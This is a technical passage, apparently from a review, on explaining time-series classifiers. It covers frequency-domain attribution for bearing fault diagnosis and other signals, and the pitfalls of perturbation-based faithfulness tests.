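The 3,076 Hz sideband contributes a little to every reading in the recording, and each reading is the sum of all components at that instant. Telling the sideband apart from the main peak takes roughly one full cycle of swelling and fading, which is about 160 readings at 12,000 readings a second. A heatmap over time has one score per reading, so it can't score the sideband separately and can at best spread its importance thinly over the whole window.

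Engineers recover the 76 Hz with envelope analysis. They combine the signal $x$ and its Hilbert transform $\mathcal{H}(x)$, a copy in which every frequency is shifted by a quarter of a cycle, into one complex number, $x + i\mathcal{H}(x)$. Its size is the envelope, the slowly changing height of the ringing, and its angle is the phase, the ringing's position in its cycle. In the two-cosine example, the envelope is $1 + m\cos(2\pi f_m t)$ (for $m$ up to 1), so its spectrum has a peak at 76 Hz. Real impacts are more abrupt than a cosine, so the envelope's spectrum also has peaks at multiples of 76 Hz, called harmonics.

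The envelope spectrum can also have sidebands. Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa explain that a defect on the inner ring moves in and out of the loaded part of the bearing once per rotation, so its impacts strengthen and weaken at the same rate. In the example, the 124 Hz peak would have sidebands at 99 and 149 Hz.

### Three networks and one expected frequency

One way to get heatmaps in this form is to train the network on envelope spectra. Lu, Bray and colleagues (2023) did this in *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis* and explained the network with Grad-CAM. They divided all frequencies by the shaft speed so that a given fault stays in the same place when the shaft speed changes. One version of their method keeps only the scores near the fault frequency and its next two multiples. This makes the explanations tidy, but it would also hide any reliance on other frequencies.

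In the same year, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, showed how to get such a map from a network trained on raw vibration. They split each recording into its envelope spectrum $z$ and its phase $r$, and rebuilt the recording from the two:

$$z = \mathcal{F}\big(|x + i\mathcal{H}(x)|\big), \qquad r = \arg\big(x + i\mathcal{H}(x)\big), \qquad x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)\cos(r)$$

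$\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform. The last formula works because every reading equals the envelope's height times the cosine of the phase. The researchers held the phase fixed at the recording's own values, which makes $x$ a linear function of $z$. The conversion then acts as one extra linear layer in front of the network. The network needs no retraining and gives the same output as before, but an ordinary attribution method now scores each frequency of the envelope.

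They tested this on Paderborn University's recordings of 6 undamaged bearings, 6 with artificially damaged outer rings and 5 whose outer rings had failed in accelerated lifetime tests. They cut the recordings into quarter-second pieces of 16,000 readings. Three networks learned to tell healthy bearings from artificially damaged ones at 1,500 rotations a minute: a convolutional network, an LSTM (which reads the signal step by step and keeps a memory) and a fully connected network. The researchers then tested the networks on the real faults, first at the same speed and then at 900 rotations a minute.

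They also built a simple stand-in for an engineer. It raised an alarm whenever the fault frequency and its harmonics accounted for more than a certain share of the envelope's energy. In the table, recall is the share of faults detected, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Model | Recall, training data | Recall, real faults | Precision, real faults | Recall, slower shaft | Precision, slower shaft |
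|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.988 | 0.581 | 0.994 |
| LSTM | 0.993 | 0.814 | 0.991 | 0.524 | 0.996 |
| Fully connected | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.958 | 0.462 | 0.487 |
| Stand-in for an engineer | 0.815 | 0.751 | 0.701 | 0.844 | 0.657 |

On the training data, nobody could have told from recall which network would cope with real damage. Decker and colleagues asked whether the explanations could. They measured what share of the total attribution fell on the expected frequencies:

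$$\mathrm{IAS} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of envelope frequency $i$, and $\mathcal{I}$ contains the BPFO and 10 harmonics, with a 2% margin because real bearings deviate slightly from the formula. A second measure compared the squared scores inside and outside $\mathcal{I}$ in decibels, so a negative value means most of the squared attribution lies outside $\mathcal{I}$. They calculated both measures with integrated gradients, the related GradSHAP, Shapley values and LIME.

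On faults that the stand-in could detect, the convolutional network aligned best with the expected frequencies, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. They ranked in the same order by recall on real faults. For one real fault, the convolutional network's map spiked at the BPFO. The fully connected network missed that fault, and its map highlighted several unrelated peaks. Heatmaps of the same recording over time had been impossible to interpret.

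The demonstration is elegant, but the evidence linking alignment to generalisation comes from only three models. If the two were unrelated, three models would still rank in the same order on both one time in six. The recall figures for real faults come from thousands of recordings but only five damaged bearings. Architecture may also explain both rankings. A convolutional network applies the same filters throughout the recording, which suits a pattern that can start at any moment, whereas a fully connected network has to learn the pattern separately for each position.

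The stand-in is a counterexample. It relies entirely on the frequencies an engineer would check, so its alignment is perfect by design, yet it did worse than the convolutional network on both measures when tested on real faults. Alignment also did not prevent the two better networks from missing more than 40% of the faults when the shaft slowed down, although their alarms were still almost always correct.

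All alignment scores were rather low at the slower speed, and part of that may be an artefact of the frequency resolution. A quarter-second recording gives one spectrum value every 4 Hz. At 900 rotations a minute, the BPFO of these bearings is about 45.8 Hz, and neither of the nearest values, 44 and 48 Hz, is within 2% of it.

### Putting a transform in front of any model

The same idea works for any transform $\mathcal{T}$ that can be undone. Converting the input to the new form and back changes nothing, so

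$$f(x) = f\big(\mathcal{T}^{-1}(\mathcal{T}(x))\big)$$

and the combination of $\mathcal{T}^{-1}$ and $f$ is a model that takes the new form as its input. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, call the added step a virtual inspection layer. They worked out the formula for LRP and the Fourier transform. If frequency $k$ has amplitude $r_k$ and phase $\varphi_k$, and reading $x_n$ has relevance $R_n$, the relevance of the frequency is

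$$R_k = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k\right) \frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

where $N$ is the number of readings. (The published version has a minus sign before the phase and leaves out $\sqrt{N}$; this one follows from the paper's own definitions.) Each reading is a sum of contributions from all frequencies, and the formula divides the reading's relevance among them in the same proportions. The total relevance therefore stays the same.

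In the earlier bearing thermometer example, the model subtracted the first reading from the second, and for readings of 20.0 and 20.5 degrees, gradient × input gave scores of −20.0 and +20.5. A signal of two readings has only two frequency components, the average (20.25) and the alternation around it (−0.25, then +0.25). Applied to these components, gradient × input gives the average a score of 0 and the alternation a score of 0.5, which equals the model's output. The scores are the same on the hotter day, when the readings are 30.0 and 30.5.

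Vielhaben and colleagues also tested a case similar to the hidden workshop hum. They trained a network on spoken digits after adding noise to every recording of "zero". The network learned the shortcut and labelled 98% of recordings with added noise as "zero", whatever the digit. The heatmap over time looked much like that of a normal network, except for some relevance at the silent start and end of the recording. In the frequency map, relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. The researchers knew from the 98% result that the network used the noise, so they could tell that the frequency map was right, and a listener could have understood it.

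In another test, a network had to detect which of four known frequencies were present in a signal. For LRP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the correct frequencies with hardly any noise, and 80% with strong noise. For the plain gradient, the figures were only 51% and 46%. Splitting the signal into ten short windows, to also show when a frequency occurred, reduced the 94% to 36%, because a short window cannot separate neighbouring frequencies. Any spectrogram has this trade-off between time and frequency resolution.

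Putting explanations in a shared form also makes it possible to compare different networks. In *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification*, Frommholz, Seipel and colleagues (2023) compared a network trained on raw sound with one trained on spectrograms. Both classified about 54% of test recordings correctly, but for the sound of drilling, the most relevant frequency was around 1,414 Hz for the raw-sound network and 528 Hz for the spectrogram network.

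### Integrated gradients in another domain

Cross-domain integrated gradients, first released in 2025, applies the same principle to integrated gradients. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, define it for any transform that is invertible and differentiable, including those that produce complex numbers. Write $g(z) = f(\mathcal{T}^{-1}(z))$ for the extended model, and let $\hat z$ be the transformed baseline. The score of component $k$ is

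$$\mathrm{IG}_k = 2\int_0^1 \mathrm{Re}\!\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_k}\,(z_k - \hat z_k)\right] d\alpha$$

with the derivative taken along the straight line from $\hat z$ to $z$. This amounts to treating the real and imaginary parts of $z_k$ as two ordinary inputs, calculating integrated gradients for each and adding the results. The scores still add up to the difference in output between the signal and the baseline.

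For the Fourier transform, the new method and a virtual inspection layer give the same map. A straight line between two spectra is also a straight line between the two signals, so both methods use the gradients of $f$ at the same inputs. The map equals ordinary integrated gradients over time, converted using the formula above with $x_n$ replaced by its difference from the baseline. Kechris and colleagues derive this in an appendix, but their final formula has a stray factor of 2 that would make the scores add up to twice the change in output.

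So the frequency map here adds no information about the network beyond the averaged gradients over time. The conversion makes them easier to read but cannot correct them. A nonlinear transform does add information, because the method then evaluates the network on different inputs. The cepstrum, for instance, involves the logarithm of the spectrum, so a straight line between two cepstra is a curve between the signals. SHAP and LIME also gain new information, because removing a frequency creates different test signals from removing a reading.

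For example, one wristband uses a network to estimate heart rate from light reflected by the skin. When the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, the map highlighted the frequency of the heartbeat and twice that frequency. In a recording with an error of 27 beats, it highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. A user could check this map knowing only that a pulse has a rate. Over the whole dataset, deleting the top-ranked 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for deleting the top-ranked 3% of readings.

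### Someone has to choose the domain

The Fourier transform suits a pulse and the envelope suits a cracked bearing, but whoever chooses between them has to know that beforehand. Kechris and colleagues warn that if the choice rests on a wrong idea of the signal, the method will produce "clean-looking saliency maps that may be semantically misleading". In their tests on five public datasets, the cepstrum gave better results than the Fourier transform on some and worse on others.

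Which spectrum to use is open to dispute, even among bearing experts. Chen and colleagues argue that the two common ones each show only half of the fault. An ordinary spectrum shows the frequencies at which the metal rings, and an envelope spectrum shows how often something strikes it. In a public set of bearing recordings, damage to the inner ring and damage to a ball both produced ringing near 3,300 Hz, and SHAP scores on the ordinary spectrum marked that region as evidence both for and against the inner-ring fault. Damage to the outer ring produced ringing at about 2,870 and 3,400 Hz, and the ringing repeated at 107.55 Hz in both bands. SHAP scores on the envelope spectrum highlighted the repetition rate but couldn't show which ringing frequency it belonged to.

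They use a map with two axes, one for the frequency of the ringing and one for how often it repeats. To calculate it, they split the recording into short overlapping windows, measure the energy at each frequency in each window, and apply a second Fourier transform to find how fast that energy rises and falls. On the outer-ring fault, the map assigned most of the relevance to the 3,400 Hz ringing.

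The two-axis map also showed that a healthy bearing was recognised partly by the absence of components typical of inner-ring and outer-ring damage. That is sensible, but it means the map colours areas where the recording has little or nothing. For the real bearings, the researchers also had to work out the "correct" components by inspecting typical spectra of each class. This shows them which differences separate the classes, but a network may have used only some of those differences.

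### A peak can light up because it is tall

A map of the envelope spectrum can credit the 76 Hz fault frequency even when the network ignores rhythm. An engineer who saw the map's brightest spot there would conclude that the network had recognised the rhythm of the impacts. But suppose the network measures only the recording's total energy. In the two-cosine example with the deepest swelling ($m = 1$), the envelope is $1 + \cos(2\pi f_m t)$. Its average level supplies two thirds of the energy and the 76 Hz component supplies one third. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero divides the credit in the same way, so a third of the attribution lands on the fault frequency, although the network would respond identically to a steady hum of equal energy.

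This map shows the contributions correctly, since the impacts did add energy, but the engineer draws the wrong conclusion from it, as with the electrocardiogram maps that brightened the R-peak because it was tall. The formula for virtual inspection layers multiplies by the amplitude $r_k$, so tall features also tend to score higher in the frequency domain. This may have affected a result from Vielhaben and colleagues. For a network that classifies heartbeats, they found that the most relevant frequency was zero, the signal's average, in 44.3% of test recordings, and concluded that the network relied on a shortcut. They may be right, but a recording that lies mostly above zero has a large average, which tends to raise the score of frequency zero whatever the network does. They did not shift the recordings up or down to see whether the classifications changed.

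The same bias affects one of the findings of Decker and colleagues. All three networks had much higher alignment on faults that the stand-in could detect than on the others. Decker and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks use different evidence when the classical symptoms are missing. But the stand-in detects a fault precisely when the expected peaks are strong, and a network that measured only energy would show the same difference. Scoring a plain copy of the envelope spectrum, as Gumpfer and colleagues did with the heartbeat signal, would have shown how much alignment comes from peak height alone. Peak height is a less likely explanation for the differences between the three networks.

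A network can also learn to recognise individual bearings. Public datasets contain many recordings of few bearings, and studies often put recordings of the same bearing into both the training and the test data. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, cite experiments in which accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60% when networks were tested only on unfamiliar bearings. A network that has memorised the strength of the impacts from one particular crack could produce a map that highlights only the BPFO, in agreement with the physics, but it would still fail on the next machine.

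Other faults have no expected location in the spectrum. Decker and colleagues show the envelope spectrum of a bearing with a real outer-ring fault but no clear peaks at the BPFO or its harmonics. Such cases were common. The stand-in missed 24.9% of the real faults and the convolutional network only 4.4%, so at least a fifth of all real faults were ones that only the network detected. The network is most useful on these recordings, but the engineer has nothing to compare its map with. Low alignment might mean that the network is using a real sign of damage that engineers don't know about, or a quirk of the test rig.

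### Asking the network for a frequency

*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) describes DENet, a network that outputs a quantity that can be checked against physics instead of a heatmap of importance. For each recording, DENet gives the type of fault, the characteristic frequency in hertz, and the moments at which it detects sudden bursts. A technician who knows the bearing's dimensions and the shaft speed can calculate the theoretical frequency for the predicted fault and compare it with the network's. In one example, the network predicted an outer-ring fault and 74.63 Hz, and the formula gave 76.32 Hz.

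On the Paderborn data, this time with artificial damage only, the predicted frequency was off by an average of 1.26 Hz for outer-ring faults and 12.35 Hz for inner-ring faults. The extra outputs did not measurably reduce the accuracy of the diagnosis. The gap between predicted and theoretical frequency was a good warning sign:

| Gap between predicted and theoretical frequency | Fault predictions | Wrong | Error rate |
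|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 Hz | 14,315 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 5–10 Hz | 1,720 | 9 | 0.52% |
| 10–20 Hz | 658 | 11 | 1.67% |
| Over 20 Hz | 1,339 | 205 | 15.31% |

The gap scored 0.970 on the ROC measure as a detector of wrong diagnoses, and 0.871 on a second dataset recorded at three shaft speeds. The network's ordinary confidence did better on both, with 0.983 and 0.969, and combining it with the gap hardly raised either score. The gap is more useful for catching errors the network makes with high confidence. Among Paderborn predictions with a confidence above 0.99, 7 of the 905 with a gap of more than 10 Hz were wrong, compared with 7 of the 15,960 with a smaller gap.

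However, the network probably does not measure the frequency. Its input is only 16 milliseconds long, enough for about 1.2 outer-ring impacts, and a single impact is not enough to determine a frequency. Chen and colleagues presume that the network infers the frequency from other features, such as how quickly the ringing fades. In training, the correct answer was always the theoretical frequency for the known fault, which at a single shaft speed is one fixed number per fault type. On the Paderborn data, the predicted frequency may therefore be little more than a second prediction of the fault type.

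To discourage this, the researchers stretched and compressed some training recordings and changed the target frequency to match. The results on the mixed-speed dataset are some evidence that this worked, with an average error of 6.10 Hz against 9.37 Hz for the best possible guess from the fault type alone. The tests on both datasets still favour the network, because the researchers cut the recordings into half-overlapping segments and do not say that they kept the training and test bearings separate. Vieira and colleagues criticise using the same bearings for both.

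The predicted frequency also doesn't explain the diagnosis. The two outputs come from separate final layers on top of a shared network, so a correct frequency doesn't show that the diagnosis depended on it. Because they share most of the network, both outputs can also be wrong together. On the Paderborn test data, the network classified 182 segments from damaged bearings as healthy, 178 of them from bearings with inner-ring faults. For most of the misclassified inner-ring faults, the predicted frequency was close to the shaft's rotation frequency, which the researchers had trained the network to predict for a healthy bearing.

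## Perturbation tests: changing the highlighted points and watching the model

An engineer who suspects that a frequency map is bright at 76 Hz only because the peak there is tall can test this by removing that component from the recording. If the network relies on it, the output should change more than when something else is removed. Perturbation tests apply this idea to whole saliency maps. They compare a map with the model's measured response rather than with a viewer's expectation, so they need neither a cardiologist nor a reference mask. However, it is hard to remove part of a signal without making the rest unlike the data the network was trained on.

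### The basic procedure

A simple perturbation test has four steps:

1. Compute the map and rank the signal's points from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the values of the top-ranked points, say the top 10%, with something uninformative.
3. Run the model on the altered signal and record how far its output for the original class drops.
4. Alter the same number of randomly chosen points and compare the two drops.

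If the map is faithful, the drop in step 3 should be clearly larger than the one in step 4.

Many studies alter the points a few at a time and plot the model's output after each step. This plot is called a deletion curve, and it should fall quickly if the ranking is faithful. An insertion curve starts with only replacement values and restores the original readings, highest-ranked first, so a faithful ranking should make it rise quickly.

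The two curves can disagree when the evidence repeats. Suppose a network can report a fault from any three of the 19 impacts in the motor recording. Deleting 16 of them leaves its output unchanged, so the deletion curve stays flat until the 17th is deleted, even if the map is perfect. The insertion curve jumps as soon as three impacts are restored.

Instead of random points, researchers often use the lowest-ranked points as the comparison. The degradation score is the average gap between the two deletion curves over $m$ steps:

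$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(q_i^{\text{least first}} - q_i^{\text{most first}}\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the model's probability for the original class after step $i$. A score near zero means the order of deletion made no difference, and a negative score means the points the map ranked lowest mattered more.

The linear model with four time points from the first section shows how much the test result depends on the replacement value. Its output was 2.4, and gradient × input ranked the tall peak first while the plain gradient ranked it last. The table gives the output after each point is deleted in turn, with earlier deletions left in place. In the upper half, zero replaces every deleted value. In the lower half, 5.0 replaces the peak, assuming the sensor reads 5.0 there in every recording.

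| Order of deletion | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted | 4 deleted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, zero | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Plain gradient, zero | 2.20 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| Random (expected), zero | 1.80 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Gradient × input, usual value | 2.40 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| Plain gradient, usual value | 2.20 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.78 |
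| Random (expected), usual value | 2.18 | 1.95 | 1.73 | 1.50 | 1.84 |

When points are replaced with zero, gradient × input easily beats random order and the plain gradient does worse than random. Both results reverse when points are replaced with the usual value, even though the model, the signal and the maps are the same.

### There is no neutral reading

Images have this problem too, since a network may never have seen a photograph with a grey square in it. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (2024) adapts the usual image masks to time series, replacing the grey patch with a run of constant values and the noise patch with random values. In a sensor signal, however, either can look like a real event.

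A reading of zero may mean that a pump has stopped. It can also be far outside the normal range, as with the bearing thermometer, where the output is the second reading, 20.5 degrees, minus the first, 20.0. Replacing the first reading with zero raises the output from 0.5 to 20.5, while replacing it with the average of the two readings lowers the output to 0.25. The choice of replacement therefore determines whether the first reading appears to have raised or lowered the output, and the sizes of the two changes differ by a factor of 80.

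Replacing the highlighted points with the mean keeps the values within the normal range but flattens the shape. In a vibration signal, the flat stretch begins and ends with a jump that the machine never produced. A network that detects bearing damage has learned to respond to sudden bursts, so it may respond to these jumps as it would to impacts. Deleting evidence of a fault could then raise the fault score. Random noise avoids the flat stretch but adds roughness, which can also be a sign of wear.

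A drop in the output can therefore mean that the change removed evidence the network was using or that the network is reacting to an unrealistic input. Flattening random points for comparison only partly separates these causes. If a map's 300 top-ranked readings form one block, flattening them creates two jumps, while flattening 300 isolated readings creates up to 600. A fairer control would flatten a block of the same length at a random place.

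### Reversing short stretches

In 2019, Schlegel and colleagues were the first to run such tests on time series classifiers. They used ten datasets, including engine recordings and heartbeats, and trained a small convolutional network and an LSTM on each. They also tested a larger ResNet-type network where the paper behind a dataset supplied one. They altered the readings with scores above the 90th percentile, then altered an equal number at random positions.

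They tried four alterations. Two changed single readings, by setting them to zero or by inverting them (subtracting each from the recording's maximum). The other two changed a short stretch starting at each selected reading, by reversing its order or replacing it with its average. The table shows the small convolutional network's normalised loss of accuracy, averaged over the datasets.

| How the readings were chosen | Zero | Inverted | Stretch reversed | Stretch averaged |
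|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain saliency map | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| LRP | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Random | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Inverting the readings picked by saliency maps lowered accuracy by 0.45, the same as inverting random readings, and LRP appeared to do worse than chance. The inversion itself is a more likely cause of these results than a poor choice of readings. In a recording centred on zero with a maximum of 3, inversion turns a reading of −2 into 5, higher than anything in the original. The network therefore receives strange values whichever readings are altered.

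Reversing a stretch keeps all its values and changes only their order. Reversing the stretches highlighted by the saliency maps caused a loss of 0.39, compared with 0.15 for randomly chosen stretches. This suggests that the network used the order of the readings as well as their values.

These results were preliminary and included no measure of how much the datasets differed. They also varied by network. On the ResNet-type models, setting the readings picked by saliency maps to zero caused a loss of only 0.06, less than the 0.13 for random readings. For DeepLIFT on the LSTM, the loss was 0.00 under all four alterations. DeepLIFT may have given every reading the same score, so that none exceeded the threshold and the procedure altered nothing.

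### The best method changes with the replacement

In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) extended the comparison to 16 replacement strategies and seven attribution methods. They altered more and more readings, up to three quarters of the signal, and counted the recordings whose predicted class changed at some point.

On FordA, a set of 3,601 engine recordings, replacing single readings highlighted by occlusion with zero changed the model's predicted class for 2,029 recordings, the most of any method. Plain saliency changed 1,744. When an extremely low value replaced whole stretches, saliency led with 2,088 and occlusion fell to 1,639. Schlegel and Keim compare such extreme values to an adversarial attack, which can change a network's output without showing how it handles normal data. They advise combining several strategies.

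In their table, the six methods other than occlusion each changed between 1,743 and 1,746 recordings under all nine strategies that replaced single readings. Six different methods are unlikely to be so close in faithfulness. With three quarters of the signal altered, the count probably reflects how the network responds to the replacement value, regardless of how each method ranked the readings.

The largest study of replacements so far is by Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*. It covers 23 replacements, 12 attribution methods (one of them random), five datasets and five network architectures. They argue against relying only on the curve produced by replacing the highest-ranked points first. A bad replacement can make this curve drop sharply whatever the ranking, and a random ranking can produce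 a plausible decline. The curve also can't show that a method has ranked the points in reverse order, and averaging the curves hides the fact that a method works on only some of the recordings.

They therefore compare the curves for the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked points, giving early differences more weight. With $n$ steps, step $i$ has weight $\big((n-i+1)/n\big)^3$, so in a test with 20 steps the tenth counts about one sixth as much as the first. They combine the result with a measure of consistency, the share of recordings with a positive difference minus the share with a negative one. The combined index is the harmonic mean of the two measures and runs from 0 to 1. However, it ignores their sign when both are positive or both are negative, so a method that reliably ranks everything backwards also gets a high score, even though its map highlights the wrong readings.

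No replacement method was best for every dataset and network. On one set of fetal heart recordings, copying the preceding stretch worked best for a ResNet, while a blend of signal and noise worked best for a simple fully connected network. Replacing readings with 100 times the recording's largest value gave an index of zero for a ResNet on FordA, because the network's output collapsed regardless of how the points were ranked. But similarly drastic replacements were among the most suitable on Wafer, a dataset for detecting anomalies in chip production.

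Averaged over all conditions, the best replacements were zero, the recording's mean and a Laplace filter. These may be nearly the same replacement. Archives usually scale recordings to a mean of zero, which makes the first two identical. The Laplace filter adds a reading's two neighbours and subtracts twice the reading, so on a smooth curve it also gives values close to zero. For one architecture on the fetal heart data, the three scored 0.7729, 0.7729 and 0.7721.

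The two studies disagree about KernelSHAP. Schlegel and Keim recommend it when computing time is no concern, while Šimić and colleagues place it with LIME among the methods to avoid. The studies used different networks and different measures, and Schlegel and Keim counted any change of class as a success, however late it came. A claim that a method "passed a perturbation test" therefore means little unless it states what replaced the original values, how much was altered and how the result was scored.

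### High scores for one class and none for the other

Averaging the degradation score over all recordings can also hide which recordings produced the result. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, calculated the score separately for each class. They tested five attribution methods on two architectures and four datasets, using six named replacements and a range of constants from −2 to 2.

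Integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and occlusion scored well on class 1 of FordB, a noisier set of engine recordings, but their class 0 scores clustered around zero. Occlusion's class 0 scores did so with all six named replacements.

To expose such gaps, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average score. For two classes it is half the difference between their mean scores:

$$\mathrm{DS}_c = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1 - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\big|$$

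When both classes have the same number of recordings, the adjusted score is the lower of the two class means. On FordA, occlusion with zero replacement averaged 0.205 for one network, the highest in that group of tests, but its adjusted score was −0.001. One class must therefore have averaged about 0.41 and the other about zero.

Baer and colleagues suspect that networks associate certain replacement values with certain classes. Suppose a network labels a motor recording "healthy" unless it detects knocks. Flattening the knocks in a faulty recording changes the label. Flattening any part of a healthy recording leaves the label unchanged, so even a perfect map of that recording scores zero. The results for constant replacement values fit this explanation. The sign of a neutral replacement should not matter, but negative values generally gave worse adjusted scores than moderately positive ones.

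Šimić and colleagues found a similar gap on FordA but explain it differently. They think the network needs fewer readings to recognise an engine symptom than to recognise its absence, so deleting the top-ranked readings affects recordings with a symptom faster. Both explanations may be true. Either way, the same method could appear to improve just because a test set contained more faulty machines.

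A low score for one class could also mean that the maps are worse for that class. Perturbation scores alone cannot show whether this is so. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) used artificial signals with known answers, and the perturbation scores often disagreed with scores based on those answers.

### Beating a random order

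Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, applied deletion and insertion to a network that predicts a product's sales for the next 16 days from the previous 90. A forecast has no class probability, so the curves show how far the predicted sales are from the original forecast. A good ranking should make this distance grow quickly in the deletion test and shrink quickly in the insertion test.

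Across 30 randomly chosen sales series, the ranking did better than a random order on both tests. The average gap between the curves was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion, and both were statistically significant. But the gaps varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44. If they followed a bell curve, the ranking would have been no better than random for about 18% of series on deletion and 27% on insertion. Kechyn therefore claims that the method is faithful across many series, but not that each explanation is.

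The test also seems to assess a different method from the paper's main one, which reveals named groups of inputs, such as recent trend and promotions, one after another. The curves need a score for each input, and these scores appear to come from a version of SHAP that Kechyn had rejected for groups because positive and negative scores can cancel out.

Random order is also a weak baseline. Last week's sales are usually more informative than those from three months ago, so ranking the days from newest to oldest might beat it too. This ranking ignores the network, just as a copy of the signal does for electrocardiograms. Including it in the test would show how much of the saliency map's advantage over random order depends on the explanation.

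### Removing frequency bands from machine sounds

For sounds, researchers can delete frequencies instead of moments. In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) tested a network that gives an anomaly score to each recording of 14 types of machine. Its input is a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. They divided the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz into five bands of 1,600 Hz, set one band at a time to zero and measured the change in the anomaly score. They then checked whether removing the bands with the highest attribution changed the score most.

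| Method | Overall rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 |

Occlusion computes its scores by the same kind of removal, but with smaller parts of the spectrogram, so its high correlation is partly due to the similarity of the two measurements. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is "naturally advantaged in this setting", but still recommend it where faithful explanations are critical.

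Despite this advantage, occlusion had a lower correlation than another method for five of the 14 machines. For the grinder, it reached 0.827 and integrated gradients reached 0.949. The overall ranking cannot show which method is most faithful in general, because the test gives higher scores to methods that predict the effect of removing a whole band. SmoothGrad measures the effect of small changes, and its low score does not mean it measures them badly.

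The same circularity may have helped feature ablation, which ranked as the most faithful method overall in the study by Šimić and colleagues. Feature ablation replaces parts of the input and measures the change in output. They used a software library's default settings, which replace values with zero, and zero was also one of the best-rated replacements in their test. Their procedure reinforces such matches because it gives a replacement more weight in the final ranking when at least one attribution method scores highly with it.

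The machine-sound results warrant caution for other reasons too. The paper describes the removal step in two ways. In one passage, the researchers compare the same network's output before and after blanking a band, while in another they retrain the network without the band. A retrained network can learn to use other frequencies, so its score shows how replaceable the band is, not whether the original network used it. The p-values are also puzzling. Each machine has 200 test recordings, yet a correlation of 0.595 has a p-value of 0.861 in one case, while a correlation of 0.380 has one below 0.001 in another.

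*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* deliberately tests the alterations on other models, measuring how much they reduce the accuracy of a group of separately trained "referee" classifiers. This shows whether the highlighted parts are useful for the task. But if the explained network had learned the workshop's hum and the referees had not, a map that faithfully showed the hum would score badly.

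The bands in the machine-sound test are also so wide that, in the earlier bearing example, the ringing and both its sidebands would fall into the second band. A map could highlight the wrong peak within that band and get the same score. Narrower bands would test this, but removing one sideband might have little effect if the network could still infer the knocking rate from the other.

### Regenerating a region instead of blanking it

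*GRAIL* tries to avoid unrealistic inputs by replacing a region with a plausible new version. It divides a heartbeat into the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave, and describes each by features such as height and width. To remove the QRS complex, it uses a statistical model of plausible curves to generate a replacement that joins the signal on either side. By default, the new region's features come from normal recordings, so a region's score reflects how much its departure from normal affected the output.

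The paper scores every method twice, once with this realistic replacement and once with a cruder one. Each score is the rank correlation between the importance a method gave each part of a signal and the effect of removing that part. The table gives the scores of three methods on artificial signals, heartbeats and the FordA engine recordings.

| Method | Artificial, realistic | Artificial, crude | Heartbeats, realistic | Heartbeats, crude | FordA, realistic | FordA, crude |
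|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 | 0.864 | 0.048 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.288 | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.426 | 0.077 | 0.311 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.227 | 0.491 | 0.662 | 0.478 | 0.043 | 0.405 |

On the artificial signals, GRAIL leads by a wide margin with one replacement and comes last of these three with the other. The paper calls this "teaching to the test", because a method does best when the test removes evidence the same way it does. This is the same circularity as in the machine-sound study, and reporting both scores shows it.

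GRAIL scored 0.374 on heartbeats with the crude replacement its competitors use, while a version of SHAP that scores windows of time reached 0.517. The gap on FordA was larger. These results do not support the claim in the paper's summary that GRAIL still wins on real data under this kind of replacement. GRAIL's lead therefore depends on accepting the realistic replacement as the better test, which is reasonable only if the generated regions are realistic.

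A direct check of the generator gave mixed results. If it describes real signals well, about 10% of new readings should fall below its predicted 10% mark, half below its predicted median, and so on. The largest deviation from this pattern was between 0.23 and 0.40, on a scale where 0 is perfect. The generator's uncertainty estimates were wrong on the datasets where GRAIL's attributions had looked most faithful.

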